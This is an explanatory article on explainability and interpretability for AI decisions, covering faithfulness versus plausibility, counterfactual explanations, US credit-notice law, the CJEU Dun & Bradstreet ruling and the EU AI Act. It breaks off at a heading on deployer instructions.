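# Explaining AI decisions to affected people and understanding AI models for oversight

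## Who asks for an explanation, and what makes one good

An explanation of an AI system is an account, in words, numbers or pictures, of why it produced a particular output or how it produces outputs in general. Most current systems need one because nobody wrote their rules down. Developers fit a machine-learning model's parameters, often billions of them, to data, and a person can't find the reason for a decision by inspecting those numbers. Two research fields work on this problem. Explainable AI (XAI) tries to make AI outputs understandable to people, mostly by explaining single decisions, while mechanistic interpretability seeks to identify the internal computations that cause a model's behavior. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues observe in *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) that the two communities have so far worked mostly in parallel.

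Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate how likely each loan applicant is to default. One applicant gets a poor score, and the employee handling the file refuses the loan. The applicant asks why, and probably also what to change before applying again. The employee, who may have many such files waiting, asks whether to accept this score or overrule it. The bank has also called in an auditor because some refusals look odd. The auditor suspects that the model has learned a pattern from old files that has no bearing on repayment, and asks what the model computes, both for this application and across thousands of others.

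An answer such as "two missed rent payments" would be useful to the applicant, who can dispute it or catch up on the rent, and to the employee, who can look for the missed payments in the file. The auditor would learn very little from it, because the bank's software could print that line whether or not the payments influenced the score.

The applicant is an affected person, someone whom a decision concerns and who usually does not operate the system. The employee is an operator, someone who uses a system's output in their work, as a doctor or an intelligence analyst might. Many research programs call operators "end users". The auditor is an overseer, which here means anyone responsible for finding out whether a model misbehaves, including developers and regulators.

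Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, describe a self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The car's developer wants to know how the software interpreted its inputs. The passenger wants to hear that the swerve spared someone's life, and a court that must decide who pays for the wall wants the rule behind the swerve. Gilpin and colleagues think an explanation made for one of these people is useless to the others. That seems too strong, because a court that doubts the manufacturer's story will also want the explanation made for the developer.

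### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper about language-processing models, defines an explanation's plausibility as how convincing it is to its reader, and its faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Later work has largely kept these definitions, and a recent survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), still sorts the evaluation of explanations under these two headings.

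An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa. For example, a system might have an extra component that writes a sentence justifying each decision, trained on justifications written by people. The component learns what people tend to say in support of such decisions, so its sentences will read well, but nothing makes them match how the model reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg think this could do real harm in a courtroom, where a judge might see a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and take the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge.

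Jacovi and Goldberg reject checking faithfulness by showing people explanations and asking whether they look right. A person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. People can report only whether the explanation matches their own idea of how the decision should be made, which is a test of plausibility. Comparing the explanation with reasons written by experts has the same problem, most clearly when the model is wrong, because a faithful explanation of a mistake should differ from the experts' reasons.

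Better decisions by users also don't prove that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking highlights and so do better at their task, although every highlight is false about the model. Such a tool might still serve the bank employee well, but explanations that look equally good for right and wrong answers would not help even the employee. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) proves that if plausibility is unrelated to whether the AI is correct, and a person relies on plausibility to accept or reject the AI's suggestions, the two together will never be more accurate than the better of them alone.

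People are also easy to satisfy. Gilpin and colleagues cite a 1978 finding by the psychologist Ellen Langer that people accept "placebic" information, which has the grammatical form of an explanation but explains nothing.

*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) distinguishes descriptive from persuasive explanations. A descriptive explanation matches the underlying model as closely as its format allows. The format might be a decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions) of a given size. A persuasive explanation gives up some of that match to suit the reader's knowledge, expectations or patience, so even honest simplification counts as persuasive. When researchers rank their methods by how users respond, methods that agree with what users already believe score well. The high scorers get published and other researchers copy them, so explanations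 can drift away from the models without anyone intending it. Herman proposes first building the descriptive explanation and checking it against the model without involving people, then simplifying it for its readers. For instance, a researcher might fit a tree forty questions deep and only afterwards cut it to ten.

The field did not follow this advice. Of 181 papers from 2014 to 2020 that proposed an XAI method and tested it quantitatively, 68 used plausibility as a criterion, according to a review cited in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* Plausibility was the most common of the review's twelve criteria.

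Faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation that a person can read approximates a far larger computation, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. A critic who looks hard enough will therefore always find a counterexample, and Jacovi and Goldberg regard the many papers that do so as unproductive. They would rather know whether a method is faithful enough for a given model and task, or for inputs similar to a given one. What counts as enough depends on what someone wants to claim. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that faithfulness can only be assessed against a definite claim, which the explanation's purpose supplies. An applicant might want to establish that missed payments lowered their score, while an auditor might want to establish that the bank's model never uses anything irrelevant to repayment. Even a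 great deal of evidence for the applicant's claim would not support the auditor's.

A faithful explanation shows what the model relies on, as *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) stresses, but not whether the model is right about the world. Gilpin and colleagues mention cancer scans on which the highlighted region was the name of the hospital printed on the image. The explanation accurately showed what a faulty model relied on. With language models that explain themselves, the worry is instead that the explanation will hide an error. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which people often found such explanations persuasive even though the answer was wrong.

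### The forms explanations take

Many explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the fact for a model that wasn't built to be readable. A common kind is feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. For an image, the scores usually appear as a heat map laid over it. LIME, a well-known attribution method, runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model to the results. A counterfactual explanation instead states how the input would have had to differ for the decision to change, as in "if you had made both rent payments, the bank would have approved the loan".

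A local explanation covers a single decision, such as this refusal, while a global one describes the model's behavior over many inputs. Dhar and colleagues match local methods to operators and affected people, who care about a particular case, and global methods to developers and auditors. They also separate behavioral methods, which relate inputs to outputs, from mechanistic methods, which look for the structures inside the model that produce its behavior. Mechanistic methods require white-box access, which means access to the model's weights and activations (the intermediate values it computes) as well as its outputs.

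Instead of explaining an opaque model, developers can build a readable one from the start, such as a short list of rules. Jacovi and Goldberg do not object to this, but they say the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs the same tests as any other. They give attention weights as a cautionary example. Many language models assign these weights to the words of their input when combining them, and researchers treated the weights as a built-in explanation until several studies cast doubt on that reading.

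### Measuring both properties

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) made the two definitions measurable in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven language tasks, including classifying film reviews and checking claims against sources. For each task, people have marked the words that support the right answer. An explanation here is a selection of words from the input.

Plausibility is then measured as the overlap between the method's selection of words and the human selection. A standard measure is intersection over union, the number of words in both selections divided by the number in at least one. For methods that score every word instead of selecting some, DeYoung and colleagues use the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is high when the words people marked rank near the top.

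To measure faithfulness they delete words and run the model again. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the model assigns to its own answer on the full input *x*, and let *r* be the highlighted words. The two measures are:

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* only)

High comprehensiveness means that the model lost much of its confidence when the highlighted words were removed, so those words mattered. For sufficiency, despite the name, a low score is better, because it means that the model is nearly as confident with only the highlighted words as it was with the full text.

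An invented case shows how far overlap and comprehensiveness can diverge. The bank's model takes as input a note from the applicant's file: "Missed two rent payments recently. Runs a bakery. Noted by Marsh." It gives refusal a probability of 0.90. Asked which words justify a refusal, bank staff mark "missed two rent payments". An explanation method highlights those four words and "recently". Four of the five words match, so the overlap is 0.80, and most applicants would readily accept the explanation. But when the auditor deletes all five words, the probability of refusal falls only to 0.89. The model has learned to associate default with the name of Marsh, the clerk to whom the bank used to send its problem files.

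| Measure | Highlight: "Missed two rent payments recently" | Highlight: "Marsh" |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the words staff marked | 0.80 | 0 |
| Probability of refusal without the highlighted words | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| Probability of refusal from the highlighted words alone | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.55 | 0.04 |

The clerk's name is the faithful explanation, and nobody would call it a convincing reason to refuse a loan.

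Comprehensiveness near zero can also have a less damning cause. If the five words about rent had given a probability of 0.88 on their own, their sufficiency score would have been an excellent 0.02, with comprehensiveness still at 0.01. The model would then have had two grounds for refusal, each enough without the other. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) describes this combination in the English explanations that language models give for text in another language. The cited evidence is sufficient by itself, but the model could have reached the same answer from other cues. The two scores therefore need to be read together.

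ERASER also reports a real case nearly as stark as the invented one. In one task, a model infers from full reports of clinical trials whether a treatment raised an outcome, lowered it or made no significant difference. Ranking the words by attention weight gave an AUPRC of 0.506, against 0.014 for a random ranking, so the attention ranking matched the human markings fairly well. But its comprehensiveness, averaged over deletions of between 1% and 50% of the words, was −0.002, about the same as the random ranking's −0.001.

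That model performed poorly, however. It scored 0.429 on F1, a measure of classification quality that runs from 0 to 1, and DeYoung and colleagues caution that for weak models the rankings hardly differ in faithfulness. The film review task is a fairer test because the model scored 0.970 on it. There, attention agreed with people more than LIME did (0.417 to 0.280) but scored lower on comprehensiveness (0.129 to 0.187). LIME scored higher on both measures in two other tasks. A score for plausibility is therefore a poor guide to faithfulness, and vice versa, though the two don't always conflict. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports a similar result for models that can exploit shortcuts, meaning cues like the clerk's name. Training methods that made explanations more plausible improved their fidelity less consistently, and one method made the models more robust to shortcuts but their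 explanations less faithful.

The ERASER measures have weaknesses. Deleting words garbles the text, which may account for some of the change in the model's confidence. Deletion also treats all highlighted words alike, even when the explanation ranks one far above another. *Noiser* (2025) therefore uses "soft" versions of both measures, which remove part of each word's internal representation in proportion to its score. Neither measure works on free-text explanations, because they have no highlighted words to delete.

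For free-text explanations, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a test that doesn't require deletion. An observer sees the model's answer to a question, with or without its explanation, and predicts how the model will answer a slightly changed version of the question. A faithful explanation should make those predictions more accurate. If the explanation mentioned only the rent, an observer would expect the bank's model to approve the same applicant once the rent was paid, and would be wrong. These tests are all proxies for a process that nobody observes directly, and their results can conflict, which is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

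### Audiences and actions

Researchers have drawn up several lists of the people who want explanations. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) distinguish six roles in *Interpretable to Whom?* and use a loan application as one of their examples. Creators build and own the system. Operators, who at a bank are the customer-facing staff, give it inputs and receive its outputs. Executors make the decision, and here they are in effect the senior staff who set the lending rules. Decision-subjects are the applicants. Data-subjects are earlier borrowers whose records were used to train the model, perhaps without their knowledge. Examiners audit or investigate.

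| Taxonomy | Affected people | Operators | Overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomsett and colleagues | Decision-subjects | Operators, executors | Creators, examiners |
| Dhar and colleagues | Subjects | Operators | Developers, validators |
| Orgad and colleagues | No separate entry | End users, domain experts | Developers, deployment engineers, policymakers and auditors |

The last row comes from *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), a position paper addressed to interpretability researchers. Its "end users" are people who trust or override an output. Its audiences do not include someone who is refused a loan by a system they do not use themselves.

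People in these roles have conflicting interests. Tomsett and colleagues point out that a lender may not want its model to be too clear to applicants, who could learn to game it. Examiners also need things that no applicant would think to ask for. To investigate a past decision, they need either the explanation the system gave at the time or a system that can reproduce its earlier state exactly, which is hard if the model has kept learning since.

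The lists also oversimplify the people on them. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) objects that role-based schemes treat roles as fairly static and confuse what people know with what they need. An auditor with little technical training might still want the detail about single cases that most schemes reserve for developers. Orgad and colleagues, by contrast, list "system-level summaries" as the desired output for policymakers and auditors. A summary may be enough for someone checking compliance with a rule, but it would not have helped anyone find Marsh.

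An actionable explanation shows its readers what they can do next, whether that is correcting an error, appealing, or changing an input. The idea comes mainly from research on human-AI interaction and on recourse, the study of how a person can get a different decision in future, for example by raising their income before applying for a loan again. Counterfactual explanations suit this purpose, and Dhar and colleagues recommend them for affected people, but also for operators and auditors.

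Orgad and colleagues want interpretability research itself to be actionable, meaning that its findings guide actions toward goals outside interpretability, such as making a model safer or more accurate. They grade work on concreteness (how exactly it specifies the action) and validation (how much evidence shows that the action helps). A remark that some finding "could inform safety research" scores low on both, while a tested method for editing a stored fact in a model's weights scores high. They also want researchers to compare such methods with ordinary ones like prompting or further training, not just with other interpretability methods. The standard is hard to meet even for researchers who accept it. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers were flagged as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer.

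An applicant uses an explanation to change their circumstances, while a developer uses one to change the model. The developer is much better placed to test whether the explanation is right. With white-box access, a developer can alter the component that the explanation identifies, check whether the predicted change follows, and repeat the test many times. An applicant gets perhaps one more try, months later, and cannot see what happened inside the model.

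Affected people seem to need reasons that are true of the model as well as plausible and actionable. In the invented loan example, an applicant who hears about the rent, pays it off and applies again through Marsh will probably be refused again, because the reason they got was plausible and looked actionable but was false of the model. Where the law obliges a lender to give its reasons, such an answer may also fall short of that duty. The example casts doubt on the testable claim that affected people need plausible, actionable reasons while overseers need faithful, complete accounts. Dhar and colleagues come close to this division when they ask for technical faithfulness in explanations for developers and accessibility in those for subjects. Even if overseers need a complete account, there may be no existing method that can supply one.

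## A refused loan: the reasons an applicant is owed

The bank in the loan example cited two missed rent payments to its applicant, although its model had based its output on the name of a clerk, Marsh. The law partly determines whether a lender may give such an answer. Lenders in the United States have had to give refused applicants their reasons for the refusal since the 1970s. In the European Union, data protection law gives applicants a similar right, but the EU's top court explained what that right requires only in 2025.

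### The American notice

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is a federal law against discrimination in lending. Under the act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the specific principal reasons in an adverse-action notice. The notice rarely lists more than four reasons. A sample form in the regulation offers wording for common ones, such as "length of employment" or "unable to verify income".

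Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, compare this old practice with newer technical methods. They point out that Regulation B requires lenders to disclose the "actual reasons" without omitting any factor that was a principal reason. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored. The rent answer sounds sensible but fails this test because the missed payments hardly affected the score. An accurate notice would have to mention the clerk who wrote the file note, which would embarrass the bank and give the applicant good grounds to complain.

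Regulation B requires a lender's stated reasons to be accurate, but under its official interpretation, the lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. It also does not have to state how far the applicant fell short or what would have been enough.

Neither the statute nor the regulation defines a "principal" reason, but the official interpretation suggests two ways to find one. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average. One uses the average among applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, the other the average among all applicants. An invented lender with a very simple model shows that the two can disagree. It calculates

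score = 400 + 5 × income − 10 × debt

with both amounts in thousands of dollars, and approves anyone who reaches 500. An applicant with an income of $30,000 and debts of $10,000 scores 450.

| | Points from income | Points from debt | Applicant's largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 150 | −100 | |
| Average of applicants who just passed | 180 | −80 | Income, by 30 points |
| Average of all applicants | 190 | −50 | Debt, by 50 points |

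With only two factors, the lender can list both, but with thirty, the choice of average could decide which four the applicant reads about. Either list would meet the official guidance. Barocas and colleagues add that it's unclear whether lenders use either method.

### What remains of the CFPB circulars

A lender that uses machine learning may not know why it refused an applicant. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for Regulation B, addressed this problem in May 2022 in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03*. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022), using a model may itself violate ECOA if the model is so complex that the lender cannot state why it refused someone. Another firm, Greenberg Traurig, told its clients that the CFPB would also not accept a generic statement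 that the applicant had not met the lender's proprietary standards. In a second circular, 2023-03, the CFPB warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason on the sample form when the real one was not listed.

Neither circular is in force in late 2026. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It said it now wants to issue guidance only when it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, and that it is cutting enforcement back to what statutes require. It also said its past guidance had often departed from the statutes, but it did not criticize either circular specifically. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

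Lenders must still give reasons, because that duty never came from the circulars. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, but the three main changes listed in Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* concern discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programs, not notices. The CFPB's explicit statement that complexity is no excuse is gone. Even without it, a lender that doesn't know its reasons can hardly comply with a rule to disclose them. However, an applicant who gets a false notice can expect less help from the CFPB.

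Some states are adding their own duties. From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show refused customers all the data that the AI used, and let them correct mistakes, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state has since adopted rules that include loan servicing and debt collection in "financial services". In Colorado, the applicant from the first example would see the whole file note, including Marsh's name. The data alone would not show that the name had decided the outcome, so the applicant would still need an accurate notice.

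*Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025) describes financial institutions experimenting with language models to turn attribution scores into readable text for their staff. It warns that such text can be plausible without being faithful to the underlying model. A lender that copied the text into a notice could therefore give an applicant the wrong reasons, and would still be responsible for the notice's accuracy.

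### A phone contract in Vienna

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria indicated that she was not creditworthy enough. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision that significantly affects them. The customer, called CK in the court papers, took the matter to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to supply that information.

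The company gave CK a score and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. It went to court, arguing that a trade secret allowed it to withhold anything more. In October 2019 the court ruled that what the company had told her did not enable her to understand how it had arrived at the score.

The explanation also appeared to be false. The score CK received indicated very good credit standing, yet the phone company had refused her based on a Dun & Bradstreet assessment. A second court, in Vienna, later saw clear signs that Dun & Bradstreet's information did not match the facts.

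CK had won, but Dun & Bradstreet gave her no further information. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. She challenged that decision, and the Vienna court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's list included the personal data that went into the score, the mathematical formula, the value CK received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to provide a list of scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires.

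In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union gave CK less mathematical detail than the expert wanted but a firmer right to a truthful explanation. She can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula would not satisfy this demand, and neither would a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The judges did not object to a formula's accuracy, but even a correct formula, which is as faithful as an explanation can be, is useless to someone who cannot read it.

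The explanation must enable CK to understand which of her personal data the company used and how. The company must provide this explanation even if the calculation is complex. The judges suggested that a national court might be satisfied if the company told her how far different personal data would have changed the result. As for the puzzling score, they held that CK could obtain her real credit profile under her general right of access to her data. If that profile differed from what the company had told her, the company would also have to explain the difference.

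The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to check for herself that the decision rested on the reasons given. The Court of Justice did not require that much. But a company that invokes trade secrets, or the privacy of other people whose data are involved, must give the protected material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. In a disputed case, the applicant may thus receive a short account, while the authority or court has fuller access and can compare that account with what the company did.

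The ruling covers decisions based solely on automated processing. It may still apply in the bank example, even though an employee formally refuses the loan. In an earlier case from 2023, about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

The judgment interprets the GDPR as it stood in February 2025, so later amendments could change its effect. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would reword the article on automated decisions and let companies refuse access requests made for purposes other than protecting personal data. Companies might try to use the second change to deny access to someone who mainly wants to contest a credit refusal. The proposal would keep the right to meaningful information about the logic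 behind a decision. The EU AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation, with different conditions.

### Counterfactual explanations

The judges' suggestion resembles one that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell made eight years earlier in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They believed that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to an explanation, a reading that the Court of Justice has now rejected. They proposed that companies give explanations anyway, in a form that would not require them to disclose the model or teach anyone how it works. In their example, a lender tells an applicant who earns £30,000 that it would have offered the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000. Such a statement could help a person understand the decision, contest it, or get a different one next time.

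To find a counterfactual, a computer searches for a changed version of the application, *x*′, that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *x* is the real application, *f*(*x*′) is the model's score for the changed one, and *y*′ is the target, the score the applicant needed. The first term is large when the changed application misses the target. The second, *d*, measures how much has changed, and so favors small changes. The number λ sets the balance between them. Wachter and colleagues run the search, then raise λ and repeat until the score is close enough to the target.

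The distance *d* has to combine changes in different units, such as dollars and years. Wachter and colleagues therefore divide the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how widely it varies in the data, and add up the results. For income, the median absolute deviation is the median distance between each person's income and the median income. This measure also tends to produce answers in which only one or two features change, which people find easier to follow.

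Suppose the lender with the simple scorecard has an applicant with an income of $30,000, debts of $10,000 and a score of 450, and the target is 500. The median absolute deviation is $10,000 for income and $4,000 for debt. When λ is 0.001, the search gives an income of $38,000 and a score of 490, because at that setting the last ten points do not justify a bigger change. When λ is 0.01, it gives $39,800 and a score of 499. As λ grows, the income approaches $40,000, and the lender can tell the applicant, "If your income had been $40,000, we would have approved the loan."

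The lender could just as truthfully have said, "If your debts had been $5,000, we would have approved the loan." That change also brings the score to exactly 500. The search selected income only because of how the two features vary among the people in the lender's data. A second lender with the same scorecard but different customers could give the explanation based on debt instead.

| | Raise income to $40,000 | Cut debt to $5,000 |
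|---|---|---|
| New score | 500 | 500 |
| Distance at the first lender (deviations of $10,000 and $4,000) | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Distance at the second lender (deviations of $8,000 and $5,000) | 1.25 | 1.00 |

Both statements are true of the model, so faithfulness is no basis for choosing between them. An applicant with $5,000 in savings would rather hear about the debt, which they could pay off this week, while someone about to start a much better job would rather hear about the income. The lender's data include neither the savings nor the new job. Choosing a counterfactual therefore involves judging what will be useful to a particular person, even when the choice is automated. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that the smallest change may not be the most helpful, and recommend offering several different counterfactuals.

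A poor choice of distance can produce absurd advice. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and law school entrance exam score. They then looked for changes that would have given each student an average prediction. When the distance ignored the features' different scales, the changes for one student included raising a grade-point average from 2.7 to 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. After they scaled the features, the same student's grade-point average stayed the same and the exam score rose from 18.3 to 34.9.

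### What an applicant can change

Barocas and colleagues object that even a well-scaled counterfactual describes a change to a database entry, while the applicant has to change something in the world. They consider a model that uses income and length of employment. The lender tells an applicant to earn more, so the applicant moves to a better-paid job. This raises the applicant's income but resets the length of employment, and the lender refuses again. If the applicant had stayed and waited for a raise, a smaller increase would have been enough, because the length of employment would have grown too. The counterfactual was true if only income changed, but the applicant had no way to change income alone.

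Other hidden assumptions concern the model. Lenders retrain their models, so advice can become outdated before the applicant has followed it. Increasing a recommended feature may not always help. A model might favor people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more, so an applicant who waits too long could lose the advantage. Lenders also set interest rates. The change that gets an applicant a high-interest loan may differ from the one that gets a low-interest loan, and an applicant who hears only about the first may never learn that a better offer was possible.

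Whether advice is useful also depends on the applicant's life outside the model. Telling someone to stay in a job longer is bad advice if they need another employer's health insurance. A lender could tailor its explanations better if it knew about an applicant's health, family and plans, but few people would want their bank to collect that information. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to intrude on people to help them make their own choices.

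Partial disclosure also gives power to whoever chooses what to disclose. A lender might choose the counterfactual that leads to its most profitable interest rate, and the explanation would still be true. Offering many counterfactuals, or a tool that lets applicants try out changes, would weaken that power. But someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model, so lenders worried about trade secrets or gaming are unlikely to disclose much more.

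Wachter and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They defend treating features as independent of one another by arguing that counterfactuals also help people find errors in their data. If the lender recorded an income of $30,000 for someone who earns $40,000, the applicant only needs to correct the record, which leaves every other entry unchanged. The defense works for such errors. They also argue that accurate causal models are very hard to build and to explain to laypeople, which is true but doesn't help the applicant who changed jobs. Wachter and colleagues have a better answer to the problem of retraining, reported by Barocas and colleagues. The law could treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that the lender must approve anyone who makes the stated change, even if the model has changed since.

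Barocas and colleagues would keep these explanations but require lenders to disclose how they generate them. They suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's best interests, like the duty a lawyer owes a client. They also call for research on what people do after receiving an explanation.

### Partial but true

The law in both places supports the view that affected people, like overseers, need faithful explanations and not just plausible ones. Neither Regulation B nor the GDPR requires a complete account of the model, so an applicant may receive four reasons out of thirty, or one counterfactual out of many. But the American notice must give the actual reasons for the decision, and the European explanation must describe the procedure actually applied in that case.

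Counterfactuals are unusually easy to check in this respect because the lender can run the model on the changed application. If the bank in the first example had done this before blaming the rent, it would have seen that its model still favored refusal without the missed payments.

Passing that check is not always enough. If an income of $200,000 would have outweighed everything else in the file, the bank could truthfully tell the applicant that it would have approved the loan at that income. The applicant would learn nothing from this about Marsh's role. Barocas and colleagues note that principal reasons and counterfactuals serve different purposes. Principal reasons identify what counted against the applicant, including things nobody can change, while counterfactuals usually describe an easy way to get a different result. An applicant deciding whether to contest a refusal needs the principal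 reasons, but someone planning a new application may get more from a counterfactual, provided it doesn't leave them believing that they could have controlled the outcome when they couldn't.

### Patterns across applicants

Even an accurate and well-chosen notice describes only one decision. Suppose Marsh works at a branch where most customers belong to an ethnic minority. Each refused customer could get a truthful notice that mentions the clerk, but none of them could tell from it that the bank was turning down members of the minority far more often than other people. To see that, someone would have to compare the results for hundreds of applicants from different groups.

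More ordinary reasons can hide the same problem. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A notice that cites rental history may be accurate, but the applicant cannot learn from it whether rental history stands in for race or whether it predicts repayment.

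In the law school experiment, Wachter and colleagues published counterfactuals for five students. To get an average prediction, both black students would have had to be white, among other changes, while the three white students would have needed only a different exam score. A white student who read their own explanation would have seen no sign that the model used race. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual that changes a person's race is evidence that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. They expect large-scale statistical analysis to be better at uncovering systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions.

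In the United States, federal agencies now do less of that work. Regulation B used to include an "effects test", under which a neutral-looking policy could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even without intent to discriminate. Lawyers call this disparate impact. The April 2026 amendments, which took effect on 21 July, removed the test. The CFPB also closed every examination and investigation that relied on disparate impact, according to Legal 500's *CFPB Releases Annual Fair Lending Report For 2025* (2026). Under the new rule, a neutral criterion is still unlawful if a lender designs or applies it as a proxy, intending to discriminate. A model that picked up Marsh's name from old files without anyone noticing would not meet that description.

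Two nonprofits and two companies that analyze lending data for bias have sued to overturn the change. But ECOA protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* argues that a victory for the plaintiffs might therefore help only future applicants. For now, enforcement against disparate impact depends more on the states. Legal 500's *Consumer Finance Regulatory And Litigation News And Trends* (2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general have reaffirmed that they will keep using disparate impact. Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026) reports that Illinois has enacted a disparate impact standard for credit decisions.

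## The EU AI Act: different information for affected people, deployers and regulators

Under the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in June 2024, several groups get information about the same AI system, each for a different purpose. The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, including those for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, policing and assessing creditworthiness. The company that develops such a system and puts it on the market is the provider, and an organization that uses it in its work is a deployer. If the bank in the loan example were in the EU and had bought its model from a software company, the software company would be the provider and the bank the deployer.

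The Act also covers general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these models, while national authorities supervise most high-risk systems.

| Reader | What the Act provides | Purpose | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected people | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (Article 86) | Understand and contest a decision | 2 August 2026, with uncertain effect before December 2027 |
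| Deployers | Instructions for use (Article 13) | Interpret outputs and use them properly | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
| National authorities | Technical documentation (Article 11); data and sometimes source code (Article 74) | Check that a high-risk system complies | Documentation: 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems; access powers: 2 August 2026 |
| AI Office | Documentation of general-purpose models (Article 53); access for evaluations (Article 92) | Check compliance and investigate large-scale risks | Documentation: 2 August 2025; evaluations: 2 August 2026 |

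### What the applicant can ask for

Under Article 86 of the European Commission's consolidated text, an affected person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of an Annex III system, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or a similarly serious effect on the person, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

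The GDPR right in the Austrian phone case depended on full automation, but the Article 86 right does not. If a bank employee considers an applicant's score and then refuses the loan, the applicant may still ask for an explanation. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Shortly before the Act's adoption, an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program on algorithms in society, argued that Article 86 may add little for those who read the GDPR as already containing a right to explanation, but could still be useful. It probably adds most when a person makes the final decision.

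Explaining the system's role partly means describing how the bank's staff use the score. An honest explanation might be that an employee made the decision, but that staff follow the score in nearly every case. The bank can learn this from its own files without any interpretability method. The bank will find it harder to state the main elements of the decision if it doesn't know what drove the score.

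Article 86 does not expressly require the "actual reasons", as American law does, but a false explanation could still breach it. The Court of Justice has held that "meaningful information" in the GDPR must describe the principles actually applied, and it could well read "meaningful explanations" the same way. The European consumer organization BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. If the explanation cites rent payments when the model relied on the clerk's name, the applicant will dispute the wrong factor.

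### Instructions for the deployer

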